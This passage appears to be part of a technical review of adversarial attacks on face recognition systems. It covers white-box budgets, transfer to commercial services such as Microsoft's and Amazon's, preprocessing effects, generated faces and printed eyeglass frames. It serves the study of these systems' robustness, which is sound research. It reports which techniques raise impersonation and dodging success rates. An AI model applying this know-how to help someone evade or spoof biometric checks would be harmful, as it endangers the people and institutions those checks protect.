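A mean gradient magnitude of about 0.00024 is therefore enough. At that slope, changing one value by a single brightness step moves the cosine by about a millionth. If every gradient entry had this magnitude, random changes of the same size would typically move the cosine by 0.284/√37,632, or about 0.0015. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with a match threshold in place of a class boundary.

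ArcFace is much easier to fool than in this example. Yang and colleagues found that the median FGSM budget needed for impersonation was 1.42 brightness steps, compared with 8 in the example. If the typical pair starts with a cosine of 0, the mean slope along the step must be about 0.0014 per value, nearly six times the slope in the example.

The threshold also determines whether dodging or impersonation is easier. A cosine of 0.284 is an angle of 73.5 degrees, so an attacker who starts at 90 degrees from the victim has to turn his embedding by 16.5 degrees. If two photographs of the same person have a cosine of 0.7, they are about 46 degrees apart, so dodging requires a turn of about 28 degrees. A stricter threshold would make dodging easier and impersonation harder.

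### White-box results from RobFR

The benchmark covers 15 ordinarily trained face networks, four of them public and well known. The main tests use Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection with 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. Yang and colleagues used the same-person pairs for dodging and the different-person pairs for impersonation. They chose the threshold that gave each network its best accuracy on LFW.

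Each reported figure is the median, across all pairs, of the smallest budget at which a search found a successful attack. The table gives some of these medians under the max norm, in brightness steps. The ResNet-50 and ShuffleNetV1 networks were trained with CosFace's loss.

| Network | Dodging, one step | Dodging, 20 steps | Impersonation, one step | Impersonation, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
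| FaceNet | 1.75 | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.31 |
| CosFace | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 2.02 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The medians for all 15 networks are at most 2.64 steps. The linear argument began with changes too small for an image file to record, and these results are much closer to that limit than the 64 steps used on MNIST digits. However, many of the budgets are fractions of a step, which an attacker would have to round to save the picture as an ordinary file.

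Impersonation needed a smaller budget than dodging on every network except FaceNet. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as the harder attack, but that fits their black-box results better than these white-box ones. In white-box verification, both attacks push a single score towards the same threshold, so the attack whose score starts closer has the advantage. The LFW thresholds are also fairly lenient, and a bank or border agency would probably choose a stricter one.

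Yang and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture affects robustness more than its loss function. Their dodging results support this, with the 20-step median ranging from 1.17 to 1.78 among eight architectures trained with CosFace's loss, and from 1.41 to 1.78 among five versions of one architecture trained with different losses. For impersonation, though, the losses made slightly more difference, with medians of 0.92 to 1.41 against 0.77 to 1.09 for the architectures. The dodging range across losses may have little to do with the losses themselves. The networks at its two ends were trained with AM-Softmax and CosFace's loss, which have the same formula, so other training details or chance must have caused the difference between them.

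The benchmark also includes attacks limited by the 2-norm, which can change some pixels more than others. For impersonation on ArcFace, the one-step attack needed a root-mean-square change of 0.80 steps under this limit, compared with 1.42 when it changed every value equally. The two figures would be equal in a linear model whose weights all had the same magnitude. ArcFace therefore seems to respond much more strongly to some pixels than others, and the attack's effect comes from many small contributions of unequal size.

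### The same network with and without its class layer

Most attacks manipulate class scores, which a system without a class layer doesn't produce. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) tests whether such a system is harder to attack, using VGG Face, a network trained to name 2,622 people. The attacks targeted the complete classifier and two systems that compared embeddings from its second-to-last layer, one by Euclidean distance and one by cosine.

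They averaged the embeddings of up to 50 photographs of each person to make a template. They then compared 130,233 other photographs with every template and used the more than 341 million comparisons between different people to set thresholds at a false accept rate of 0.001. The cosine system's threshold was a similarity of about 0.85, far above ArcFace's 0.284. But the two networks arrange faces differently, so we can't tell from the thresholds which system is stricter.

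Their attack, LOTS, computes the gradient of the squared distance between the photograph's embedding and a target embedding. It scales the gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value is one brightness step, subtracts the result from the photograph, and repeats until the system accepts the photograph as the target. Unlike FGSM, it preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) had already made images that imitate another image's internal representation, but they used the slower L-BFGS method.

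Rozsa and colleagues chose twelve attackers, six of whom were in the network's training set. They took one photograph of each and tried to make the system recognise it as each other person in the collection, in at most 500 steps per attempt. Attacks on the complete classifier succeeded about 98.3% or 98.4% of the time, while attacks on the systems that compared embeddings reached every target. The images that fooled the embedding systems were also slightly closer to the originals, on a score computed by aligning two images and comparing their structure. By this measure, the cosine system was the easiest to attack, although it recognised unaltered faces more accurately than the Euclidean one.

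The attackers from outside the training set did not do consistently better or worse than those inside it, and individual faces mattered more. Images of the actor Hugh Laurie needed some of the most visible changes, which Rozsa and colleagues suggest is because a distinctive face starts farther from everyone else's. On the complete classifier, the failures involved largely the same 41 to 45 targets whichever attacker was used. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble recognising those people even in ordinary photographs.

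The finding that comparing embeddings is less secure needs qualification because the systems define success differently. The classifier accepts a target only if that person outranks all 2,621 others. The other systems require only that one distance fall below a threshold, and an unaltered photograph would meet that threshold for two or three strangers on average. This more lenient test may explain some of the gap. A stricter threshold would narrow the gap, though Rozsa and colleagues expect that their attack would still succeed with more visible changes to the image. The experiment does establish that removing the class layer gives no protection.

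### Moving features and cruder distortions

An attack can also change a face in ways that a pixel budget measures poorly. In *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) slightly shift 68 points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw and warp the photograph to match. Like FGSM, the attack follows the sign of the loss gradient, but with respect to the positions of these points instead of pixel brightness. It fooled a face classifier trained on 10,575 people 99.86% of the time, taking 2.8 steps on average. A version that moves or stretches each facial feature as a unit, to keep the face looking natural, succeeded 99.96% of the time.

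When Dabouei and colleagues limited the first attack to one region of the face, it succeeded 82.5% of the time on the nose and 12.5% on the jaw. The first attack still fooled networks adversarially trained on pixel perturbations more than half the time, while FGSM fooled them less than a fifth of the time. This training had evidently prepared them better for changes in brightness than for changes in shape.

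Dabouei and colleagues say that the network's prediction is highly linear around the true positions of the features. As evidence, they varied eight properties of the face, such as the position of the nose and the scale of the mouth, and plotted the average probability of the correct person. The probability was highest near the true values and fell on both sides. A linear function has no such peak, so the curve is at most nearly straight on each side. The attack can also change only 136 coordinates, so adding up many small changes helps it far less than it would help an attack on 37,632 pixel values.

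Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) argue in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient. They drew thin black lines across photographs, flipped high-order bits in randomly chosen pixels, and covered parts of the face. They altered half the images in two collections, MEDS (858 frontal photographs) and PaSC (4,688 snapshots). The table gives genuine accept rates at a false accept rate of 1%.

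| System | MEDS, unaltered | MEDS, lines | MEDS, bit noise | PaSC, unaltered | PaSC, lines | PaSC, bit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 66.7% | 49.5% | 43.8% | 39.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| VGG Face | 78.4% | 50.3% | 45.0% | 54.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| LightCNN | 89.3% | 80.1% | 71.5% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Commercial system without deep learning | 24.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% | 40.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |

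On PaSC, these distortions damaged VGG Face about as much as two kinds of perturbation computed by learning algorithms. But the distortions were much larger. Flipping the highest bit of a pixel changes it by 128 brightness steps, while the computed perturbations were nearly invisible. Goswami and colleagues therefore show that face networks are fragile in more than one way, but their result does not contradict the linear explanation, in which the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size.

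The sharpest falls also seem to come partly from a stricter threshold for accepting a match. If Goswami and colleagues chose the images to alter at random, about a quarter of all pairs contained no altered image. At the original threshold, those pairs alone would have kept VGG Face's genuine accept rate near 14%, but it fell to 3.2% and 1.3%. The threshold that gives a 1% false accept rate must therefore have become stricter, presumably because the network gave altered images of different people similar embeddings. A deployed system would normally keep its old threshold, so it would accept more genuine users, and more strangers, than these figures suggest.

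Goswami and colleagues also built a detector that compares the activity in each layer with its average on undistorted faces. With VGG Face, it correctly classified at least 99.7% of PaSC images as distorted or undistorted, but only 84% to 87% of MEDS images. They then switched off the filters that reacted most to distortion and smoothed the image. On PaSC, this raised VGG Face's genuine accept rate on distorted images from 14.6% to 24.8%, still less than half its original value. Neither result shows how well the defence would work against an attacker who designed perturbations to evade it.

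### Whether face networks respond linearly

None of these attacks tests the linear explanation directly. For image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur traced the gradient along the whole line from an image to its adversarial version. No published study appears to have done the same for face embeddings.

Tang and colleagues blended photographs of two different people in a hundred equal steps and measured the cosine distance between each blend and the first photograph. Averaged over 10,000 pairs, the distance rose almost in proportion to the share of the second photograph. The root-mean-square deviation from a straight line was 0.028 for a ResNet-101 trained on 60,000 photographs and 0.011 for one trained on 4 million. Two other architectures showed the same trend with somewhat larger deviations. Tang and colleagues call this property "nearly local linearity" and use it to build better surrogate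 models.

Despite its name, this property does not show that the network is linear, because it describes an average over thousands of pairs. If the distance jumped suddenly at a different point along the blend for each pair, the average could still rise steadily. Blending two faces also changes the image much more than an adversarial perturbation does, and in a different direction.

A network that was exactly linear up to the final scaling would fail the test. If two strangers' embeddings were perpendicular and equally long, an equal blend of the photographs would have an embedding 45 degrees from each. Its cosine distance from the first would be 0.29, whereas a straight line would give 0.5. Over the whole blend, the deviation would be about 0.15, more than ten times what Tang and colleagues measured for their best network. The embeddings must therefore follow a curved path for the distances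 to rise so evenly.

Yang and colleagues' comparison of one-step and iterative attacks is more relevant because it uses small perturbations in adversarial directions. If the score were linear in the pixels, the signs of the gradient would never change, and 20 steps would achieve no more than one. But the median budget for one step was 18% to 66% larger than for 20 steps in dodging (about 39% for the typical network) and 9% to 63% larger in impersonation (about 25% for the typical network).

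These results support only the loosest of the three meanings of "linear" distinguished earlier. A single step based on the gradient at the original photograph can succeed with a slightly larger budget, but the gradient changes enough that recomputing it helps the attacker. The evidence covers distances of only one to three brightness steps and, as with classifiers, doesn't show that linearity causes the weakness.

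Yang and colleagues also tested adversarially trained face networks, where attacks needed much larger perturbations. With standard PGD training, the median dodging budget was 12.94 steps for the one-step attack and 10.34 for the iterative one. The one-step attack thus needed 25% more, a smaller gap than for most ordinary networks, even though the perturbations were several times larger. This suggests that adversarial training makes face networks closer to linear near their input images, as it does with classifiers.

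A more direct test would need only the gradient at the original photograph. For ArcFace, the earlier calculation gave a mean slope of about 0.0014 along a successful FGSM step. If the mean gradient magnitude at the original photograph were the same, the tangent plane there would correctly predict the attack's effect. A larger value would mean that the slope decreases along the step, and a smaller value would mean that it increases.

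## What transfers between face recognition models

Two face recognition networks may be trained on photographs of entirely different people, but both are trained to place photographs of the same person close together, which gives some reason to expect adversarial examples to transfer between them.

### Fifteen open networks and two commercial services

Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 networks in turn as the surrogate and tested its perturbations on the other 14. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness steps, about three times the largest median budget in their white-box tests. They also perturbed photographs using four public networks (ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace) and submitted the results to face comparison services run by Microsoft and Tencent, without knowing how either service worked or what data it was trained on.

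Dodging attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time against Microsoft's service, and impersonation attacks 65.0%. The attacks succeeded less often against Tencent's service, but Yang and colleagues did not find it reliable enough for security-critical use. Ordinary errors explain very little of the Microsoft result, because the service classified 98.8% of the 6,000 unaltered LFW pairs correctly and so made only about 72 errors. Even if these were all false matches or all false non-matches, they would make up only 2.4% of the 3,000 pairs in the corresponding test.

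Impersonation was harder than dodging in the transfer tests, although it usually needed a smaller budget in the white-box tests. The reason is probably geometric. In the earlier example, two photographs of the same person have a cosine of 0.7, and the match threshold is 0.284. The smallest turn that dodges is 28 degrees, directly away from the reference embedding, but a turn of 66 degrees in an unrelated direction also works because it lowers the cosine to 0.7 × cos 66°, which is about the threshold. A turn in an unrelated direction does almost nothing for impersonation, since it leaves the attacker's embedding nearly perpendicular to the victim's. A perturbation that no longer turns the embedding in the intended direction after transfer can therefore still dodge.

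Even so, impersonation transferred much better than targeted attacks on ImageNet, where perturbations from a single surrogate produced the chosen class at most 4% of the time. Part of the reason may be that impersonation only requires a face to pass the match threshold, while a targeted ImageNet attack must make the chosen class score higher than 999 others.

Among the open networks, perturbations transferred well within an architecture family, and lightweight networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to fool with perturbations made on almost any surrogate. Transfer was also strong among three networks trained with angular margins (AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace). FaceNet was the worst surrogate. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it has an unusual architecture, Inception-ResNet, and was the only network trained with the triplet loss.

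The benchmark can separate some of these causes. Yang and colleagues trained seven architectures with CosFace's loss and one architecture with five different losses, so only one of the two factors changes within each group. They did not vary the training data as a factor. FaceNet differs from the other networks in both architecture and loss, so we cannot tell from its results which is responsible. The evidence about angular margins is also limited, because two of the three networks share an architecture and a loss formula, and the third has a closely related architecture.

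### Changing one factor at a time

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, varied training data, loss and architecture separately. All three comparisons included a ResNet-50 trained with the ordinary softmax loss on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 490,000 photographs of 10,575 celebrities. Each comparison added three networks that differed from this one only in the factor being varied.

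They tested impersonation with changes of up to 10 brightness steps on 10,000 pairs of faces that did not match before the attack. They set each network's threshold at a false accept rate of 0.001. These are the success rates of a plain iterative attack:

| What differs from the WebFace ResNet-50 | Computed on the WebFace ResNet-50, tried on the other three | Computed on the other three, tried on the WebFace ResNet-50 |
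|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5–11% | 31–66% |
| Loss | 10–24% | 6–27% |
| Architecture | 12–40% | 13–52% |

All three factors matter, but their order differs between the two columns. Different training data reduces transfer the most in the middle column, yet networks with different training data are the best surrogates in the last column. This is probably because the other three collections are larger, and networks trained on them make better surrogates whether or not the attacked network shares their data. The 66% came from VGGFace2, which has 3.3 million photographs of 9,131 people in varied poses and at different ages.

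The results in the architecture row support the family effect. The two highest figures both involve SENet-50, a ResNet-50 with an added mechanism for reweighting its features. The same loss and training data alone can't explain the high transfer between these two networks, because pairs with much lower transfer also had them in common.

The results for different losses make Yang and colleagues' explanation for FaceNet less likely. The network trained with the triplet loss was the best surrogate of the four, and its perturbations fooled the CosFace network 57.8% of the time and the ArcFace network 61.3%. Using an angular margin in both networks didn't give a consistent advantage either. Perturbations computed on the CosFace network fooled the ArcFace network more often than those computed on the softmax network (31.6% against 24.4%), but perturbations computed on the ArcFace network fooled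 the CosFace network less often than those computed on the softmax network (16.9% against 20.7%). FaceNet's poor transfer therefore probably has more to do with its architecture, training data or some other detail of its training.

### Transfer methods made for faces

An attacker could use the surrogate's class layer from training to find the person in the training set whom the network ranks highest for the victim's photograph, then perturb his own photograph towards that person. Zhong and Deng compared this with moving the embedding of the attacker's photograph directly towards the embedding of the victim's. Over the 12 pairings of networks with different training data, the class-based attack succeeded 11.2% of the time on average and the embedding-based attack 27.8%.

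This makes sense because two networks trained on different people have different lists of classes. The stranger in one list who looks most like the victim may not be in the other, but both networks produce an embedding for the victim. Zhong and Deng likewise suggest that face networks' embedding spaces have more in common than their class outputs do.

DFANet gets some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single surrogate model. At every step of the attack, it applies dropout to the surrogate's convolutional layers, switching off a random selection of their outputs, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network. Switching off too many outputs destroys the surrogate's ability to recognise faces and makes its gradients useless.

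The impersonation rates in the table are averages over the 12 pairings in each comparison. The general methods, momentum and random transformations of the photograph, also improve transfer between image classifiers.

| Attack | Networks differ in training data | Networks differ in loss | Networks differ in architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 27.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| Dropout | 63.5% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
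| Momentum | 39.1% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Momentum and dropout | 85.2% | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| Momentum and transformations | 78.7% | 85.6% | 81.9% |
| All three | 88.3% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Dropout more than doubled the plain attack's success rate. The dropout attack took 1,500 steps and the plain attack 13, but giving the plain attack more steps made almost no difference. Dropout added only 5 to 10 points to the success rate of momentum and transformations combined, perhaps because that combination already averages out many of the same peculiarities.

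Zhong and Deng also tracked the distance between attacker and victim during the attack, on 100 pairs. Compared with the plain attack, the attack with dropout reduced this distance less on the surrogate but more on the attacked networks. We would expect this if much of the plain attack's perturbation exploits weaknesses that only the surrogate has.

Yang and colleagues noted that image classifiers tend to rely on similar regions of a picture, while face networks can rely on different ones. Maps of the pixels that matter most show that one face network may depend on the area around the eyes and another on a different part of the face. A perturbation concentrated on the region the surrogate relies on may therefore miss the region the attacked network uses. Their method, landmark-guided cutout, covers small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at each step, so that the attack cannot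 depend on any one of them. It transferred better than momentum alone. It also transferred better than a version that covered the same total area at random positions, so the choice of landmarks matters.

Newer attacks also add variation during the computation. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) classes diverse parameters augmentation, presented at CVPR 2025, as an attack that does this by altering the network's internal features.

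### Detection, cropping and resizing

Experiments on open networks often start with faces that the researchers have already cropped and aligned. A deployed system crops and aligns faces itself, with its own detector and resizing method. Croft and colleagues isolated the effect of these steps by using the same ArcFace network for the attack and the target system, changing only the detector or the resizing method.

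They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities, with seven detectors. The table gives some of the success rates for LowKey with a budget of 8 brightness steps. LowKey is an attack designed to protect people's photographs from face recognition.

| Detector in the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
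| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 48% |
| MediaPipe | 57% | 22% | 99% | 54% |

Changing the face detector could reduce an attack's success rate from 100% to 22%, even when the recognition network stayed the same. Perturbations transferred almost without loss between MTCNN and RetinaFace, which crop faces in much the same way.

The linear explanation accounts for this well. A different crop shifts and rescales the pattern, so many changes land where the network responds with the opposite sign, and their effects partly cancel, as with random noise. Croft and colleagues give a related explanation, that different crops change which parts of the face matter most to the network. But for attacks that used the Centerface detector, the overlap between crops explained only 15% of the variation in how much they weakened.

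Some of the high success rates are hard to interpret. When the attack used MTCNN and the system used Dlib, 96% of the attacks succeeded, even though the altered photograph had an average cosine of 0.56 with the original. When the system used OpenCV instead, the cosine was lower, at 0.39, but only 66% succeeded. The match threshold must therefore be much stricter with Dlib. Croft and colleagues set the threshold separately for each system, to accept 5% of strangers, so Dlib's crops probably make strangers' embeddings more alike. In that case, many unaltered photographs of the same person would also fail to match, but Croft and colleagues don't report how many. The cosines are a better measure of the attack's effect because they don't depend on the threshold. When the attack and the system both used MTCNN, the average cosine was −0.58, so changing the system's detector to Dlib undid most of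 the attack's effect.

The resizing method made little difference to transfer. LowKey's average cosine stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 for all 16 combinations of four resizing methods. The momentum attack failed when it used nearest-neighbour resizing, but it failed almost as badly on a system that resized photographs the same way, so this was not a failure of transfer.

A perturbation can weaken its own effect by shifting the region that the face detector crops. In the main experiments, Croft and colleagues kept the crop from the original photograph. When they ran the detector, MTCNN, again on the altered photographs, the detected region moved slightly, overlapping the old one by about 94%. That shift alone raised LowKey's cosine from −0.58 to −0.30.

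Averaging the attack over several detectors and resizing methods recovered much of the loss. LowKey's success rate against a system that used OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. But the attack drew on the same collection of detectors as the test, so it could succeed less often against a detector outside that collection.

Preprocessing does not reliably stop transfer either. Zhong and Deng inserted their perturbations into 4,069 of the original LFW photographs and submitted the standard pairs to four commercial services, which detected and cropped the faces themselves. Amazon's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 69.3% and Microsoft's from 98.1% to 70.9%. Guessing would score 50%. The LFW protocol normally uses the threshold that best separates the pairs, so these figures understate how many decisions would change at a fixed threshold.

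### Generated faces

Some recent attacks produce a new or heavily edited face instead of adding a small perturbation. They show how much face networks have in common, but a limit on pixel brightness changes is not a suitable measure of how much they alter the image.

*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) edits a photograph with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. For each pair of people, the method trains a small set of extra weights that move the edited face's embedding towards the victim's in several face networks at once. A mask confines the changes to the parts of the face that matter most for identity. The paper reports an average impersonation rate of 85.9% in black-box tests on four networks, about 16 points higher than that of a method based on pixel noise.

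They describe the results as photorealistic, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.18 decibels. That corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 brightness steps over the whole photograph. The background hardly changes, so the face must change by more than that. The comparison with pixel noise is therefore between changes of different sizes.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, Khedr, Xiong and He (2023) edit only the visible attributes that most affect a network's answer. They report an 80.5% success rate for black-box impersonation. Their black-box method can use the attacked model's output to adjust the edit, so the figure may not measure transfer alone.

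Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, generate faces that a system accepts as the victim even though they look like someone else, for instance a person of another sex. Their method depends on the shape of the embedding space. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere, and Kim and colleagues conjecture that faces with a common attribute, such as men's faces, fill a smaller sphere of fewer dimensions within it.

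The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/d. Keeping only k coordinates and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a vector whose squared cosine with the original averages k/d. With d = 512 and k = 128, this is 1/4, which gives a cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. Kim and colleagues say that many systems accept angles of up to about 70 degrees. A woman's embedding can therefore have a point on the men's sphere close enough to count as the same person, and a network that turns embeddings back into pictures can generate a picture of the corresponding man.

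This works because a threshold of 70 degrees accepts a very wide range of embeddings, so no fragile feature or carefully aimed pixel change is necessary. The claim that the smaller spheres exist is the weaker part of the argument. The evidence is that pictures drawn from mixtures of men's embeddings still looked like men, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

To attack a system whose embeddings are hidden, Kim and colleagues describe a face by its similarity to each of a fixed set of reference faces. They conjecture that the same list of similarities describes roughly the same person in every well-trained network. This would be true if one network's embedding space were approximately a rotated copy of another's, because rotation leaves all similarities unchanged. They tested the conjecture by turning 10,000 random lists of similarities into pictures with each of two networks.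 A third network classified almost all the resulting pairs as the same person when the reference faces came from one attribute's sphere, fewer when they were random photographs, and hardly any when they were random pixels.

The headline result, a success rate of over 93% against Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold, is not a transfer result because it depends on 100 similarity scores obtained from the service. Without those scores, the method succeeded on LFW 48% of the time for generated men and 24% for generated women, and almost never on FairFace, a more demographically balanced collection. On a set of celebrity photographs, it succeeded between 22% and 63% of the time, depending on the attribute.

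In the FairFace results, generated images of men were accepted as the victim 0.01% of the time when the similarities were computed on the attacker's own network. When the similarities came from Amazon's service, the rate was 69%, and a further correction raised it to 94%. The attacker's own network generated the images in both cases. A given list of similarities therefore described a similar enough face in both systems, but the two systems produced different lists for the same person, which helps explain the failure.

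### Reading the success rates

An impersonation rate means little without the rate at which unaltered pairs already match. If 10% of the pairs in Ahmadieh and Karimian's test had matched before any editing, the attack would have added 75.9 points to reach 85.9%, succeeding on about 84% of the pairs that did not match at first. Zhong and Deng avoided this problem by choosing only pairs that did not match before the attack. A dodging rate should likewise be compared with the share of genuine pairs that fail to match without an attack.

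The match threshold can affect an attack's success rate as much as the choice of attack does. When Zhong and Deng computed perturbations on three WebFace networks with all their methods combined, 83.8% of the impersonations succeeded against the commercial service Face++ at a false accept rate of 0.001, and 56.7% succeeded at a rate of 0.00001. For Kim and colleagues' best results on Amazon's service, raising the required score from 0.8 to 0.99 lowered the success rate from about 99% to 41%. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier, so dodging is harder at Croft and colleagues' threshold, which accepts one stranger in twenty, than it would be at a secure site.

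Thresholds also differ between networks within one benchmark. Yang and colleagues' range from an angle of about 63 degrees for the network trained with AM-Softmax to 81 degrees for MobileNet. If strangers' embeddings start 90 degrees apart, an impersonator has to turn his by 27 degrees to fool the AM-Softmax network but only 9 to fool MobileNet. This may partly explain why MobileNet was easy to impersonate against, but it cannot explain why MobileNet was also vulnerable to dodging, which a lenient threshold makes harder.

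Overlap between the surrogate and the attacked model is harder to check. The networks in Zhong and Deng's comparisons of losses and architectures were all trained on the same photographs, so those rates may be too high for an attacker who does not know the system's training data. Nobody outside the company can rule out overlap with a commercial service. The four networks in Ahmadieh and Karimian's average may not be four independent tests, because two of them, IR152 and IRSE50, belong to the same family of residual networks.

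### Shared directions or shared features

In the simplest version of the linear explanation, a perturbation transfers if the gradients of the surrogate and the attacked network point in similar directions. Some of the evidence on faces fits this well. Averaging over many versions of a surrogate improves transfer, as expected if the networks' gradients have a common component. A shifted crop weakens the attack, which makes sense if many small changes have to line up with the network's response.

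The linear explanation accounts less well for the differences between surrogates. The angle between two networks' gradients is the same whichever one is the surrogate, but perturbations from the VGGFace2 network fooled the WebFace network 66% of the time, while those from the WebFace network fooled the VGGFace2 network only 7% of the time. This ninefold difference does not seem to arise just because the WebFace network is easier to fool, since perturbations from the other two surrogates fooled it only 1.4 and 2 times as often as the VGGFace2 network. The comparison is rough because success rates do not rise in proportion to the strength of an attack, but a single shared direction does not seem to be enough to explain the results.

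The asymmetry is easier to explain if, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, models share adversarial examples because they rely on the same features of the data. A network trained on many varied photographs of each person may learn mostly features useful for recognising faces in general, which other networks will also respond to. A network trained on a smaller collection may rely more on features specific to that collection. Perturbations computed on the first network would then transfer widely, while those computed on the second would not.

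Generated faces also transfer without any fine pattern of pixel changes, which suggests that the models share features. Kim and colleagues found a regularity that is linear in one sense, since the same mixture of reference faces gives a similar person in different networks. But it concerns how embeddings relate to one another, while the 2015 argument was about how networks respond to pixels.

The shared-feature and linear explanations are compatible, as they are for image classifiers. Shared features better explain which face networks attacks transfer between, and the linear argument explains why changes of 8 or 10 brightness steps are enough. A direct test would measure the angles between different face networks' gradients, at the original photograph and along the path of the attack, and check whether those angles predict how often attacks transfer in each direction.

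## Printed, worn and projected perturbations

The attacks described so far all change an image file. Someone standing in front of a camera cannot edit the file and can only change his appearance, by wearing something, sticking something to his face or shining light on it. The pattern must still work after printing and as the lighting, the distance and the position of his head change. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) note that these perturbations must be much stronger than digital ones for a camera to pick them up. This makes it hard to fool the model, avoid human notice and cope with changing conditions all at once.

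### What printing and movement destroy

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues compared the size of a digital perturbation with the error that printing introduces. Their digital attacks on whole faces always succeeded, with a mean change of 1.7 brightness steps. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the mean error was 22.9 steps. They concluded that such an attack would probably fail even if someone could apply the perturbation to a real face.

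The size of the error can't be the whole explanation, because independent errors mostly cancel in a linear model. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the aligned 1.7 steps would still have roughly ten times the effect of independent errors this large. But real errors such as blur, colour shifts and small movements affect neighbouring pixels together and can erase a fine pattern entirely, so the attacker needs a coarser one.

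### Few pixels, large changes

Most physical attacks therefore cover part of the face. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p,

where p is the pattern and M is 1 at the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The budget is now the number of covered pixels, and each of those pixels can change by as much as the printer or projector allows.

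In a linear model, large changes to a few pixels can shift the output as much as small changes to every pixel. The eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues designed cover about 6.5% of the image. If every covered value starts at mid-grey and moves about 127 steps in the most damaging direction, the output shifts as much as if every value in the image had moved about 8 steps, assuming weights of similar size everywhere. Eight steps is a typical limit for digital attacks on face networks.

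A real patch would probably achieve less, because a smooth pattern cannot match the sign of every weight. Changes of 127 steps are also far larger than the one to three steps over which the white-box tests showed face networks to be even loosely linear. A successful patch is therefore weaker evidence for the linear explanation than a successful FGSM attack.

The number of pixels an attack changes matters in practice. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, digitally added three stickers to photographs and varied their size. Increasing the area of each sticker by 56% raised the impersonation rate from 17% to 57% on ArcFace and from 58% to 89% on CosFace.

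Covering part of a face can prevent a match even without an adversarial pattern, because it hides information. A dodging experiment therefore needs a control in which people wear an ordinary object of the same size and shape.

### Optimising over many views

A pattern computed for one photograph may stop working when the wearer turns his head. The usual remedy is to optimise it over many simulated views at once. For impersonation, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, write the problem as

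minimise Σᵢ wᵢ L(Tᵢ(x) + η, y) subject to a limit on η.

Here x is the attacker's photograph and y is the victim's. Each Tᵢ shifts, rotates or rescales the attacker's face, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and L is the distance between the two embeddings. Adding up the gradients keeps what the views have in common and averages out what is specific to each pose, just as it does for different models when an attack uses several surrogates.

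Computing the loss for every view takes time, so Nguyen and colleagues blend the views into one average image and optimise on that. This would give the same gradient as averaging over the separate views if the loss were linear in the pixels, but it isn't. They also optimise on the original photograph to make sure the pattern works there.

### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues attacked networks that still had a classification layer. They built two recognisers, one for ten people and one for 143, by keeping nearly all of VGG Face and training only a new classification layer, and they had full access to both. Three of the researchers wore printed eyeglass frames in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The team took 30 to 50 photographs per session and measured the share that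 fooled the network. The last column gives the share that did so with confidence above a threshold that keeps ordinary false accepts at or near zero.

| Recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
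| 143 people | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each wearer had one randomly chosen victim per recogniser, so the impersonation results rest on six pairs of people, and they varied greatly between pairs. With frames added digitally, every impersonation attempt had succeeded on both recognisers.

Wearer C could not dodge the smaller recogniser at all with the standard frames and needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

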